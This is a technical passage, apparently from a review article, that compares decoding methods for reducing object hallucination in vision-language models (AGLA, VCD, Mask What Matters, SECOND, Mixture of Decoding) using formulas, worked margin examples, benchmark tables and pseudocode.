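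*Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) compares three ways of filling a masked area. The tests used LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's COCO images with the corrected RePOPE labels, and masked 80% of each image. The table gives the F1 scores.

| POPE version | Black | Image's mean colour | Blurred original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.7 | 90.5 | 89.4 |
| Popular | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| Adversarial | 86.4 | 86.2 | 86.0 |

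Black did at least as well as the other fills, but this result doesn't transfer directly to AGLA. Chen and colleagues hide the most prominent regions and subtract the resulting scores, so their method may work better when the fill disrupts the model's answers. A blurred object probably remains recognisable, which would weaken the contrast. AGLA adds the scores from its masked view, so the model's answers on that view need to be good. A blurred background might work better than a black one here because it would keep the general setting while removing detail, or worse because the model could still recognise a road, for example, and infer objects that aren't there.

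The best evidence that black pixels do limited harm in AGLA is that the masked image alone, as described earlier, scored higher than the original image on POPE's popular version. Any harm from the black areas was evidently smaller than the gain from masking, at least with sampling. This result is an average, so masking could still lower scores on some kinds of image.

### Prompts that name an absent object

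For a question about an absent object, the image has no correct region to keep. The supplement by An and colleagues shows two such cases, in which the matching model found no object and its map highlighted the background. They argue that this is useful because AGLA then hides some of the objects that are present, which could otherwise lead the model answering the question to invent another.

Two pictures can't show how often this happens, and the formula gives some reason for doubt. It keeps only positive gradients, so the highest scores go to the parts of the image that improve the match between image and text. If no car is present, those parts could be a lookalike or the road, and the mask would preserve the misleading cue.

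The map also cannot mark evidence that an object is absent. Confirming that a room contains no cat requires looking at the whole room, so blacking out part of it weakens the case for "No". A correct "Yes" needs only the patch with the cat, which makes this kind of mask better suited to confirming present objects than to rejecting absent ones.

The masking ratio limits both the damage and the benefit. If the matching model correctly gives an absent object a low similarity score, AGLA hides very little. A score of 0.1 would black out 5% of the image, so the second view would be almost the same as the first. If the matching model wrongly gives an absent object a high score, AGLA hides much more, and the part it keeps probably includes whatever caused the mistake.

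This is a problem for An and colleagues' explanation of why AGLA works, which is that the mask blocks out distracting objects. An accurate matching model would mask least on the very questions where distraction causes hallucination. One way to check would be to publish the similarity scores for present and absent objects separately. If the scores for absent objects were close to zero, hiding distractors could explain little of the fall in false alarms.

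The scores might also be less extreme than this suggests. BLIP-ITM learned from captions, and a question is an unusual caption, so the question's similarity score may be moderate whether or not the object is present. The masking ratio would then vary less between questions, and AGLA would hide more of the image when the object is absent, and less when it is present, than it would with more extreme scores.

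The method handles prompts with several objects more easily, because the formula adds up the contributions of all the tokens. An and colleagues show maps that each cover more than one named object. However, images with the same similarity score keep the same number of visible pixels, so a prompt that names many scattered objects leaves fewer for each.

### General prompts

A request such as "Please describe this image in detail" names no object. In the 2024 preprint, An and colleagues wrote that the matching model couldn't provide meaningful confidence for such prompts, so they fixed the hidden share of the image at 10% in the captioning tests to avoid losing information.

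The supplement to the 2025 conference version is more optimistic. It shows an image in which the map for a general prompt still picks out animals and a table, and attributes this to the matching model's earlier training on captions. Its settings for the captioning tests no longer mention the fixed 10%. If the adaptive ratio applied to these tests too, the amount hidden would depend on how well a request for a description fits the image as a caption, which has no obvious connection to how much of the image is distracting.

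In either version, AGLA makes one mask from the prompt and uses it for the whole caption, whether the model is about to write "backpack" or "building". For captions, the second view therefore emphasises what is generally prominent in the image, whereas on POPE it depends on the object being asked about. The caption mask could reduce hallucination by discouraging the model from mentioning doubtful background details, but it could also remove small real objects from the second view. Making a new mask for each object word, as Wang and colleagues do when they hide the patches behind a suspicious word, might be an improvement, but it would require extra runs of the matching model during every caption.

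### Does the map show what the matching model relied on?

A saliency map is faithful if the regions it highlights are those that determined the model's output. The usual test is to remove a region and measure how much the output changes. *Multimodal Image Segment Attribution* describes how to build a map this way with Captum, a software library for explaining model outputs. Captum divides the image into segments, replaces them with a plain colour and ranks them by how much the output changes. This requires running the model repeatedly, while GradCAM needs only one forward and one backward pass.

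GradCAM saves time by using gradients to estimate which regions matter. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in an attention weight, but AGLA deletes entire regions, which can have a considerably different effect. If an image contains two cars, removing either one may barely change the similarity score, although both matter together. The plain colour used in a removal test also brings back missingness bias, so neither GradCAM nor a removal test gives a perfect reference.

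The ALBEF result on RefCOCO+ measures whether the heatmap coincides with the object a person had in mind, which a map can do without being faithful. For example, a matching model might recognise a car partly from the road while its map centres on the car. This would be harmless for AGLA when the car is present, but the same reliance on the road could give an empty road a high similarity score.

The locations in the GradCAM map are also somewhat uncertain. BLIP-ITM's image encoder uses self-attention, so by the time the text attends to a patch, the patch's feature vector contains information from other parts of the image. An and colleagues explain that this mixing in the vision-language model causes feature-level masking to leak information. It should also affect the matching model's map, where a patch can receive a high score because of something elsewhere in the picture.

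*gScoreCAM* (2022) reports that saliency methods designed for convolutional networks, such as GradCAM, often produce noisy heatmaps on the convolutional version of CLIP, possibly because its channels respond to many different things. Using only the 300 channels with the highest gradients, out of 3,072 in one version of the model, made it possible to locate the most important objects in a complex scene. Weighting by gradients therefore doesn't guarantee a clean map, though BLIP-ITM's maps may not have this fault because its architecture is different.

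AGLA's map has to keep the regions that help the vision-language model answer, even if it doesn't perfectly reflect what BLIP-ITM relied on. The gain that Tiong and colleagues obtained over random patches is good evidence that a map can do this for a network other than the one that produced it. AGLA's own advantage over random masking also supports this. Both results are averages over many questions, so they can't show whether the map is equally useful for present and absent objects. Researchers could test the map directly for present objects by using the outlines in COCO's annotations to calculate how much of each object survives the mask.

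### The circularity objection

Chen and colleagues criticise AGLA for depending on signals that vary with the prompt and the model. They warn that the method is circular if biased attention guides the mask meant to correct that bias. Their method instead takes its saliency map from DINO, a vision network trained without text.

Taken literally, the objection doesn't apply to AGLA. An and colleagues consider the attention maps of LLaVA and similar models deficient, but AGLA's mask comes from BLIP-ITM, which has its own weights and never receives LLaVA's attention. BLIP-ITM may therefore detect a small object that LLaVA misses. The objection is stronger against methods that build the mask from the vision-language model's own attention.

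A weaker form of it still holds. The two models have different weights, but they learned from similar data, including COCO photographs, so they may share some false associations, such as the one between roads and cars. The second model helps least with the mistakes they share.

BLIP-ITM can also introduce errors by missing an object that LLaVA would have recognised, so that the mask blacks it out. Its maps may be less reliable for images unlike its training data, such as diagrams or medical scans, though DINO's would not necessarily be better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mask may sometimes hide regions relevant to the question, because DINO's map does not depend on the prompt. Prompt-based matching is designed to avoid this problem.

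The quality of the matching model seems to matter only moderately on POPE. When An and colleagues used a much smaller version with 120 million parameters, LLaVA-1.5's F1 score fell from 84.58 to 84.11, still above the roughly 79.3 from ordinary sampling. A smaller model may be good enough to find common objects, or much of the gain may not depend on an accurate mask.

Using a separate model makes it harder to tell where the gain comes from. BLIP-ITM's similarity score already estimates whether the object is present, and AGLA passes some of this information to LLaVA through the size and position of the mask. A useful baseline would answer the POPE questions from the similarity score alone, with a threshold chosen on other images. If that worked nearly as well as AGLA, the gain would come more from BLIP-ITM's estimate than from directing LLaVA's attention.

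## Adding or subtracting the second set of scores

Researchers often group AGLA with contrastive decoding methods such as VCD, although AGLA adds the logits from its second image and VCD subtracts them.

AGLA and VCD both run the model twice per token and use the same rule to discard unlikely tokens, and An and colleagues based their code for adjusting the logits on VCD's. Later papers classify AGLA in different ways. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) lists it among attention-based methods but describes its implementation as a contrastive-decoding loop. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) puts it in a separate family, visual amplification, because it enriches the visual features instead of only reshaping probabilities. That description fits AGLA's masking step better than its final step, which only changes probabilities. *Beyond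 Logits* (2026) presents contrastive decoding as a form of subtraction, which would exclude AGLA.

### The two formulas

Let $z(y \mid v)$ be the logit of token $y$ when the model receives the original image $v$, the prompt and the answer so far. AGLA replaces it with

$$z_{\text{AGLA}}(y) = z(y \mid v) + \alpha\, z(y \mid v_{\text{masked}})$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the influence of the masked image. At $\alpha = 2$, the masked image counts twice as much as the original. An and colleagues use this value in all their main experiments except InstructBLIP on MME, where they set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

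VCD uses a copy of the image with added random noise:

$$z_{\text{VCD}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid v) - \alpha\, z(y \mid v_{\text{noised}})$$

Leng and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$. The formula can be rewritten as $z(y \mid v) + \alpha\,[z(y \mid v) - z(y \mid v_{\text{noised}})]$, so VCD starts with the original logits and increases their difference from the noised logits. Image generators use the same formula in classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of a text prompt by amplifying the difference between predictions with and without it.

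Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding logits multiplies probabilities. If $P$ stands for the model's probabilities, the two methods sample from distributions proportional to

$$P(y \mid v)\, P(y \mid v_{\text{masked}})^{\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(y \mid v) \left(\frac{P(y \mid v)}{P(y \mid v_{\text{noised}})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) derives the text version of the second expression. AGLA scores a token highly if both images support it, whereas VCD does so if the original image supports it more than the noised one does.

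### Why one method adds and the other subtracts

AGLA adds the second set of logits because its masked image should make the relevant object easier to recognise, so those logits are further evidence for the right answer. VCD subtracts the second set because its noised image should make the model rely on its learned priors. If noise raises the score of a hallucinated word, the difference between the original and noised logits is negative for that word, so VCD lowers its score.

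Subtraction comes from contrastive decoding for text. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) call the large, strong language model the "expert" and the small, weak one the "amateur". Faults such as repetition are more common in small models, so a token is suspect if the amateur gives it almost as much probability as the expert does. In one example, the expert ranked repeats of "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" above the correct continuation, "1961", which it gave a probability of only 0.1. Subtracting the amateur's log-probabilities from the expert's put "1961" first.

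Adding and subtracting can each do harm if the second image doesn't have its intended effect. If the masked image hides the object or keeps a misleading cue, AGLA adds scores that favor a wrong answer, at double weight. If the noised image leads to a better answer than the original, VCD pushes the model away from that better answer.

### A worked example with margins

For a question whose answer is "Yes" or "No", only the margin matters. Subtracting the formula for "No" from the formula for "Yes" gives

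$$m_{\text{AGLA}} = m + \alpha\, m_{\text{masked}}, \qquad m_{\text{VCD}} = (1+\alpha)\, m - \alpha\, m_{\text{noised}}$$

where $m$ is the margin on the original image. If the model chooses only between these two answers, the probability of "Yes" is $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

Suppose a model is asked about a car that isn't in the image, and its margin is 0.4. It leans slightly towards the wrong answer, with a 59.9% probability of "Yes". The numbers for the second images are invented too:

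- **AGLA:** the mask hides the road, and the margin on the masked image is −0.7. With $\alpha = 2$, the combined margin is 0.4 + 2 × (−0.7) = −1.0, and the probability of "Yes" falls to 26.9%.
- **VCD:** noise makes the image harder to read, and the margin on the noised image is −0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined margin is 2 × 0.4 − (−0.5) = 1.3, and the probability of "Yes" rises to 78.6%.

VCD makes this error worse because the model scores "No", the correct answer, higher than "Yes" on the noised image, and VCD subtracts those scores. VCD would have helped if noise had strengthened the false "Yes" enough. The next table applies both formulas to the same second-image margin, keeping the original margin at 0.4. The object is absent, so a lower probability of "Yes" is better.

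| Margin on the second image | AGLA margin (α = 2) | "Yes" under AGLA | VCD margin (α = 1) | "Yes" under VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −1.0 | 26.9% | 1.5 | 81.8% |
| −0.2 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 1.0 | 73.1% |
| 0.0 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 0.8 | 69.0% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 76.9% | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | 91.7% | −0.2 | 45.0% |

Some evidence suggests that noise often moves the model towards "No", as in the example. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, recorded the answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave on the noised images alone. The share of "Yes" answers fell from 39.2% on the original images to 28.2% on the noised ones for POPE's random COCO questions, and from 54.0% to 41.3% for the adversarial GQA questions. Subtracting logits that lean towards "No" tends to push the combined answer towards "Yes", whether or not the object is there.

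The model also answered 76.7% of the COCO questions correctly from the noised images, so VCD subtracts scores that usually favour the right answer, rather than scores from a view that mainly produces hallucinations. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the subtraction depends on how the two margins differ, not on which answer each favours.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the shift occurs because noise hides objects, so the model fails to detect them. They asked LLaVA-1.5 how many uncut fruits an image contained, and it wrongly answered four. As they added more noise, the answer fell to three, then two, then none. With VCD, the model still answered four. This example is only one image, and Leng and colleagues found that noise made models invent common objects more often. Noise could have both effects, making a model miss some real objects and guess at others.

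### Averaging and extrapolation

AGLA's margin can also be written as

$$m_{\text{AGLA}} = (1+\alpha)\,\frac{m + \alpha\, m_{\text{masked}}}{1+\alpha}$$

The fraction is a weighted average of the two margins, so it always lies between them. In the example it is −0.33, which would give "Yes" a probability of 41.7%. Multiplying the average by three lowers this probability to 26.9%. The masked image therefore changes the answer, and the multiplication makes the model more confident in the new one.

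AGLA averages the two margins, so an answer that scores higher on both images also scores higher in the combined result. The masked image can overturn the original answer only if its margin for the other answer is more than $1/\alpha$ times the original margin, or more than half of it when $\alpha = 2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the setting for InstructBLIP on MME, the masked margin would need to be over ten times the original, so the masked image can rarely change the preferred answer there.

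VCD extrapolates instead. With $\alpha = 1$, it doubles the original margin and subtracts the noised one, so it can favour an answer that the model scores lower on both images. For example, if the original margin is −0.5 and the noised margin is −1.5, both favouring "No", VCD's margin is −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5, which gives "Yes" a 62% probability.

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* describes a similar weakness in text generation. It proves that contrastive decoding is equivalent to linearly extrapolating the logits of a hypothetical, much larger language model. This can prevent the method from producing the most obvious answer when the weaker model already gives that answer a high probability, because subtraction lowers the answer's score relative to other answers, even when both models are right.

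An and colleagues describe adding and subtracting the second set of scores as complementary, and they found that VCD scored higher on POPE when they replaced the original image with the masked one. Some later methods switch between adding and subtracting.

### The sharpening effect

AGLA changes the model's answers even when the second image adds no information. Suppose the masked image produces exactly the same logits as the original. The combined logits are then

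$$z(y \mid v) + \alpha\, z(y \mid v) = (1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid v)$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the logits by $T$, so this is the same as sampling from the original image at a temperature of

$$T = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 2$, the temperature is one third, so a margin of 0.4 becomes 1.2 and the probability of "Yes" rises from 59.9% to 76.9%. A margin of −0.8, as in the first example about a car, becomes −2.4, and the probability of "Yes" falls from 31% to about 8%.

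VCD's formula doesn't lower the effective temperature when the two images produce the same logits, because $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z = z$. O'Brien and Lewis included the factor of $1+\alpha$ in their text version to separate the strength of the contrast from the sampling temperature. AGLA could do the same by dividing its sum by $1+\alpha$, which would leave only the weighted average. Comparing the sum with the average, both with sampling, would show how much the second image contributes apart from the lower temperature.

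VCD can also sharpen the distribution. If the model scores both answers equally on the noised image, the margin there is zero and VCD's margin is $(1+\alpha)m$. At $\alpha = 1$, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The factor of $1+\alpha$ therefore prevents sharpening when noise has no effect on the answer, but not when noise makes the two scores equal.

An and colleagues interpret AGLA as sampling at a temperature that adapts to each prediction. The temperature is lower when the two images lead to similar predictions and higher when the predictions differ, which makes other tokens more likely to be chosen. They also note that a larger $\alpha$ acts like a lower temperature.

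This interpretation works when the original and masked margins have the same sign, but only partly when their signs differ. Changing the temperature can bring a margin closer to zero, but it can't change its sign. With an original margin of 0.4 and $\alpha = 2$, AGLA acts like a higher temperature only if the masked margin is between −0.2 and 0. Below −0.2 the preferred answer changes, and below −0.4 the model becomes more confident in the new answer than in the old one. AGLA is meant to make corrections of this kind.

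### When the mask hides very little

When the matching model correctly gives an absent object a low similarity score, the masked image is almost the same as the original, and the two will probably produce similar logits. The sum would then mostly reinforce the original answer, right or wrong. This is an inference from AGLA's formula and masking rule, not a measured result.

Suppose a car is absent, and the margin for "Yes" is 0.4 on the original image and 0.35 on the nearly identical masked image. The combined margin is 1.1, and the probability of a false "Yes" rises from 59.9% to 75.0%. If both margins had the opposite sign, the probability of a correct "No" would rise by the same amount.

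Reinforcing every answer can still raise accuracy, because models are right more often than wrong on POPE. For example, a model might score the right answer higher on 80% of the questions and the wrong answer higher on the other 20%, always by a margin of 1.5. With ordinary sampling, it gives the higher-scoring answer 81.8% of the time, so its accuracy is about 69%. Tripling every margin raises accuracy to about 79%, close to the 80% of greedy decoding. The whole gain comes from less random sampling, since the wrong answer still scores higher on the same questions.

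The inference is weaker if questions about absent objects get moderate similarity scores. A small mask could also cover the one patch that misled the model, though this is unlikely if the matching model associates that patch with the object.

### The plausibility constraint

Combining logits can promote tokens that make no sense. In the contrastive decoding paper, Li and colleagues give the example of "NetMessage", to which the expert assigned a probability of about three in a billion. The amateur's probability was tens of thousands of times lower, so the difference between the log-probabilities was larger than for any sensible word. Combining logits can also penalize tokens that are easy to predict. After the first part of "unicorn", both models gave the second part a probability of about 0.99, so the difference was close to zero and worse continuations scored higher.

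They solved both problems with a plausibility constraint, which VCD and AGLA also use. It keeps a token only if

$$P(y \mid v) \ge \beta \max_w P(w \mid v)$$

and sets the probability of every other token to zero. The threshold $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Only the original image counts here, so the second image can't bring back a token that the constraint has removed. If a single token remains, the model outputs it regardless of the second image. Leng and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$, and An and colleagues use 0.5 in most of their experiments.

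AGLA needs the constraint less than VCD does, because it adds the two sets of scores, and a token must have some support from both images to get a high total. An et al. still consider the constraint important for captions, where the masked image lacks much of the scene and could otherwise dominate the choice of words.

Suppose the next word in a caption could be "car", "tree" or "bicycle", with the following invented probabilities. Other words share the remaining probability and are ignored here.

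| Word | Original image | Masked image | AGLA without the constraint | AGLA with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.30 | 0.10 | 8% | 14% |
| tree | 0.20 | 0.30 | 49% | 86% |
| bicycle | 0.10 | 0.40 | 43% | 0% |

The product for "tree" is 0.20 × 0.30² = 0.018, and the product for "bicycle" is 0.10 × 0.40² = 0.016, so the two words would be almost equally likely without the constraint. The constraint excludes "bicycle" because it requires a probability of at least 0.15 on the original image. This helps if the bicycle is an artefact of the mask, but hurts if the bicycle is real and the mask has made it easier to see.

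### How far the second image can reach

The constraint is simpler in terms of logits. Taking logarithms of both sides shows that a token survives if its logit is within $\ln(1/\beta)$ of the highest one. For a "Yes" or "No" question, both answers survive only if

$$|m| \le \ln\frac{1}{\beta}$$

An equivalent condition is that the model gives its preferred answer a probability of at most $1/(1+\beta)$. The table shows this limit for the five values of $\beta$ that An and colleagues compared.

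| β | Largest margin at which both answers survive | Highest probability the second image can overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 90.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 0 | none, except in a tie |

At AGLA's usual setting of 0.5, the masked image can overturn only answers to which the model gives a probability of two thirds or less. It could change the false "Yes" in the worked example, which has a probability of 59.9%, but not a false "Yes" with a margin of 1.0, or a probability of 73.1%. AGLA would give that second wrong answer every time, even if the masked image clearly showed an empty road, whereas ordinary sampling would answer "No" 26.9% of the time.

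Within the limit, the masked image has a lot of influence. The largest original margin it can act on is 0.69, and with $\alpha = 2$, a margin of only 0.35 in the other direction, or a probability of 58.6%, is enough to overturn it. AGLA therefore works almost like a rule that keeps the model's original answer when the model is reasonably confident in it, and otherwise lets the masked image largely determine the answer.

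The same limit applies with greedy decoding, so AGLA can change the ordinary greedy answer only on questions where the model's margin on the original image is 0.69 or less. AGLA could correct at most one error per such question, and researchers could count these questions from the original logits without making any masks.

The constraint also makes sampling less random, with or without a second image. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a cell phone that isn't in the image. LLaVA-1.5 gave "Yes" a probability of 8.8% and "No" 91.2%, so sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, "Yes" would need a probability of at least 9.12%, so the constraint removes it and the model always answers "No". In the imaginary model with margins of 1.5, setting $\beta$ to 0.5 would remove every less-preferred answer and raise accuracy from 69% to 80% without a second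 image.

At $\beta = 1$, only the most probable token remains a candidate, so AGLA becomes greedy decoding on the original image and the masked image has no effect. An and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On COCO's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.53% with AGLA at $\beta = 1$ and 83.63% with ordinary greedy decoding in a separate comparison, and the hit rate was 76.27% in both. A fair test of the masked image would use greedy decoding as its baseline, since ordinary sampling has neither the constraint nor the lower temperature.

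These limits apply when "Yes" and "No" are the only serious candidates. If another opening word, such as "The", is more probable than either, the constraint compares both answers with that word and may remove one or both.

### The full procedure

The pseudocode below puts the steps together. `model` returns one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

```
masked = mask_image(image, prompt)      # matching model, once per prompt
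answer = []

repeat:
    z  = model(image,  prompt, answer)
    z2 = model(masked, prompt, answer)

    score  = z + alpha * z2
    cutoff = max(z) + ln(beta)

    for each token i:
        if z[i] < cutoff:
            score[i] = -infinity

    next = sample(softmax(score))
    append next to answer

until next ends the answer, or the answer reaches the length limit
```

This becomes VCD if the first line adds noise to the image instead of masking it and the score becomes `(1 + alpha) * z - alpha * z2`. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score instead of sampling one.

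The mask depends only on the image and the prompt, so it can be computed before the model starts to answer. For LLaVA-NeXT, the implementation in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* uses a separate program to make all the masked images in advance, because BLIP needs an older version of a software library than the rest of the code.

Both runs of the model receive the text generated so far. This hardly matters on POPE, because the first token usually determines the answer. In a caption, an invented word becomes part of the input for both runs, and masking the image doesn't remove it. AGLA can stop the model from choosing such a word, but it can't remove one that is already in the caption.

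## Other ways to choose and use a second view

Any method with a second view must specify which regions to alter, how to alter them, and whether to add or subtract the resulting scores. AGLA uses a matching model's map to find the least relevant regions, blacks them out, and adds the scores. Related methods differ from AGLA in one or more of these choices.

Three methods from the months before AGLA covered much of this range. *Contrastive Region Guidance* (2024) contrasts the model's scores with and without a relevant region. When the regions were supplied in advance, it raised accuracy by up to 11.1 points on ViP-Bench, a collection of six tasks about marked parts of images. *HALC* (2024) uses an object detector to locate what a word refers to and contrasts different crops around it. *RITUAL* (2024) uses no map. It randomly flips, rotates, crops, recolours or blurs the image and adds the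 scores from the altered copy to those from the original. Most of these changes leave the image's content intact, so part of any gain could come from adding two similar sets of logits, which sharpens the output distribution.

### Hiding the evidence and subtracting

AGLA's map depends on the prompt. In *Mask What Matters*, Chen and colleagues avoid this by using DINO, the vision network trained without text. DINO summarises each image in one extra token, and this token's attention in the last layer tends to outline the main objects. Averaging that attention over the heads and enlarging it to the size of the image gives a saliency map $S$. The method covers the most salient 80% of the pixels with the image's mean colour and subtracts the resulting logits, as VCD does:

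$$v'(p) = \begin{cases} \text{mean colour} & \text{if } S(p) > \lambda \\ v(p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad z_{\text{new}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,z(y \mid v) - \alpha\,z(y \mid v')$$

Here $p$ is a pixel and $\lambda$ is the saliency that 80% of the pixels exceed. The formula follows the paper's text. The paper's equations contain a sign, $\delta$, which the text sets to −1, but with that value they would hide the least salient pixels instead. Anyone who reimplements the method from the equations would need to reverse that sign.

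Chen and colleagues compared their method directly with AGLA. The table gives accuracy on POPE, using the corrected RePOPE labels for the COCO images. "Regular" means ordinary sampling, and the paper has no greedy baseline.

| Model and POPE version | Regular | VCD | AGLA | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 84.7 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, popular | 80.8 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
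| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 77.4 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 81.9 |
| Qwen-VL, random | 86.1 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL, popular | 83.6 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 81.1 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.9 |

The paper's method comes first in all six rows, but five of its six leads over AGLA are 0.7 points or less. All the methods sample their answers, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs on POPE, so it is hard to say how much of a 0.3-point lead is chance. The paper also ran AGLA with its default settings, but tried several settings of its own method on POPE. I read the result as a near tie, except perhaps on LLaVA-1.5's random questions.

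A near tie is not very surprising, because adding the output from an image that keeps the important regions is roughly equivalent to subtracting the output from one that removes them. Suppose the margin on the full image, $m$, were simply the sum of a contribution $s$ from the important regions and a contribution $r$ from the rest. AGLA's masked image would keep $s$, so its combined margin would be $m + \alpha s$. Chen and colleagues' second view would keep $r$, so their combined margin would be $(1+\alpha)(s+r) - \alpha r$, which is also $m + \alpha s$. In real models the contributions don't add up this neatly, and the two methods use different maps, so the equivalence is only approximate.

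The methods differ more when the map is wrong for the question. DINO's map ignores the prompt, so a fork at the edge of a crowded table might fall in the 20% of the image that stays visible. The model would then still favor "Yes" on the second view, and the method would subtract that support. But because the map doesn't depend on the prompt, the same mask can be used for every question about an image.

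In the paper's test of different mask sizes, hiding 20% of the image gave an F1 of 85.8 on COCO's adversarial questions, and hiding 80% gave 86.2. If the method worked by removing the evidence for objects, hiding four times as much of the image should probably have made more difference. The scores may be close because a small salient region already contains most of the evidence, or because part of the gain comes from the plausibility constraint, which is the same at every mask size.

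Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SECOND*, subtract coarser views of the image instead. Their method runs the model on a low-resolution copy, then adds higher-resolution patches in up to three further stages, choosing those where the model's attention was highest. If the attention is spread out, it adds more patches. With $e$ for the logits of the last stage and $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ for those of the earlier ones, the final logits are

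$$e + a(e - z_3) + b(z_3 - z_2) + c(z_2 - z_1)$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ lie between 0 and 1. Collecting terms gives $(1+a)e - (a-b)z_3 - (b-c)z_2 - c z_1$. The coarsest view is therefore never added, while a middle view is subtracted or added depending on which coefficient is larger. The weights sum to one, so the formula doesn't sharpen the distribution when all the stages agree.

On COCO's popular questions, the method raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 87.7% to 89.7%, compared with 88.2% for VCD. The results table doesn't specify the baseline's decoding rule. F1 was 86.5 for the baseline, 87.1 using every patch at all four scales, 87.5 with patches selected by attention, and 89.2 with the subtraction added, so most of the F1 improvement came from the subtraction. Recall rose from 78.8% to 85.1%, but the false-alarm rate, calculated from accuracy and recall, also rose, from about 3.4% to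 5.7%.

### Switching between adding and subtracting

*Mixture of Decoding* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one kind of second view for both operations. It averages the attention from the last input token to each visual token over all layers and heads. It then keeps the 20% of visual tokens with the most attention, about 115 of LLaVA-1.5's 576, and sets the others to zero. This is feature-level masking, so it has the same leakage problem as AGLA's feature-level variant.

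The method then compares the model's next-token probabilities $P$ on the full image with its probabilities $Q$ on the attended tokens. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

If the divergence is at most 0.05, the method treats the model's attention as correct and adds. Otherwise it treats the attention as wrong and subtracts:

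$$z_{\text{new}}(y) = \begin{cases} z(y \mid v) + 4\,z(y \mid v_{\text{att}}) & \text{if } D \le 0.05 \\ 2\,z(y \mid v) - z(y \mid v_{\text{att}}) & \text{if } D > 0.05 \end{cases}$$

It also applies the plausibility constraint with $\beta = 0.5$. When the two sets of logits match, adding them divides the effective temperature by five, compared with three for AGLA.

The two views can favour different answers even when the divergence between them is small. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% for an object that isn't in the image, and only "Yes" and "No" are possible. The table shows the result for four invented probabilities on the attended tokens.

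| "Yes" on the attended tokens | Divergence | Operation | Final probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.063 | subtract | 20.0% |
| 60% | 0 | add | 88.4% |
| 40% | 0.020 | add | 22.9% |
| 20% | 0.086 | subtract | 90.0% |

The method was designed for cases like the first row, where the attended region is misleading and subtraction corrects the error. In the third row the two views favour opposite answers, but the method still treats them as agreeing, and adding them happens to give the right result. Stronger evidence for the correct answer can make the result worse, as in the last row, where the attended tokens point even more clearly to "No" but the method now subtracts them and becomes 90% sure of the wrong answer.

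### Does agreement mean that the attention was right?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence for their rule. On POPE, correct answers mostly had a low divergence, while wrong ones had a long tail of high values. In captions, the divergence had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of mentioned objects that were invented. These results make the divergence a useful warning sign, but they don't establish that it measures whether attention was correct. It could partly measure confidence, because a model that is very confident in its answer will often stay confident when it loses part of the image, and confident answers are more often right.

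The two views can also agree because they share a mistake. Most of the invented objects that Wang and colleagues studied seemed to depend on the patches with the most attention, so a view that keeps exactly those patches would probably reproduce the errors. The two views would then agree, and the method would add the mistaken scores at four times their weight. Errors that come from the text alone would pass the agreement check for the same reason.

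Disagreement is also ambiguous, because the attended tokens may mislead the model or the discarded 80% may have contained something it needed. The second problem probably affects questions about position, on which Qwen-VL's MME score fell from 113.3 with sampling to 103.3 with the method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suspect that zeroing tokens weakens the model's sense of relative position.

To overturn a wrong answer with these weights, subtraction also requires that answer's margin in the attended view to be more than twice its original margin. A large divergence alone doesn't guarantee this.

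The most informative experiment compares switching with always adding and always subtracting. The table shows total scores out of 800 on MME's existence, count, position and colour subtasks.

| Model | Sampling | Always add | Always subtract | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 510.0 | 615.0 | 620.0 | 638.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 581.7 | 603.3 | 603.3 | 613.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 595.0 | 638.3 | 633.3 | 653.3 |

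Adding and subtracting the same view gave almost the same improvement. For LLaVA-1.5, either fixed rule gave more than 80% of the gain over sampling. If the content of the second view caused the improvement, the effects of opposite operations should have differed more. A simpler explanation is that both variants include the plausibility constraint and tend to make sampling less random. A greedy baseline would test this directly, but the paper compares its method only with sampling at a temperature of 1 and with other contrastive methods.

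Switching added another 10 to 18 points. On subtasks this small, that could be only a few answers, and all the runs used a single random seed. Still, the advantage held on average across thresholds from 0.02 to 0.08, so it doesn't depend on one particular threshold. The advantage was more sensitive to the mask, and keeping 15% of the tokens instead of 20% lowered LLaVA-1.5's total to 616.7.

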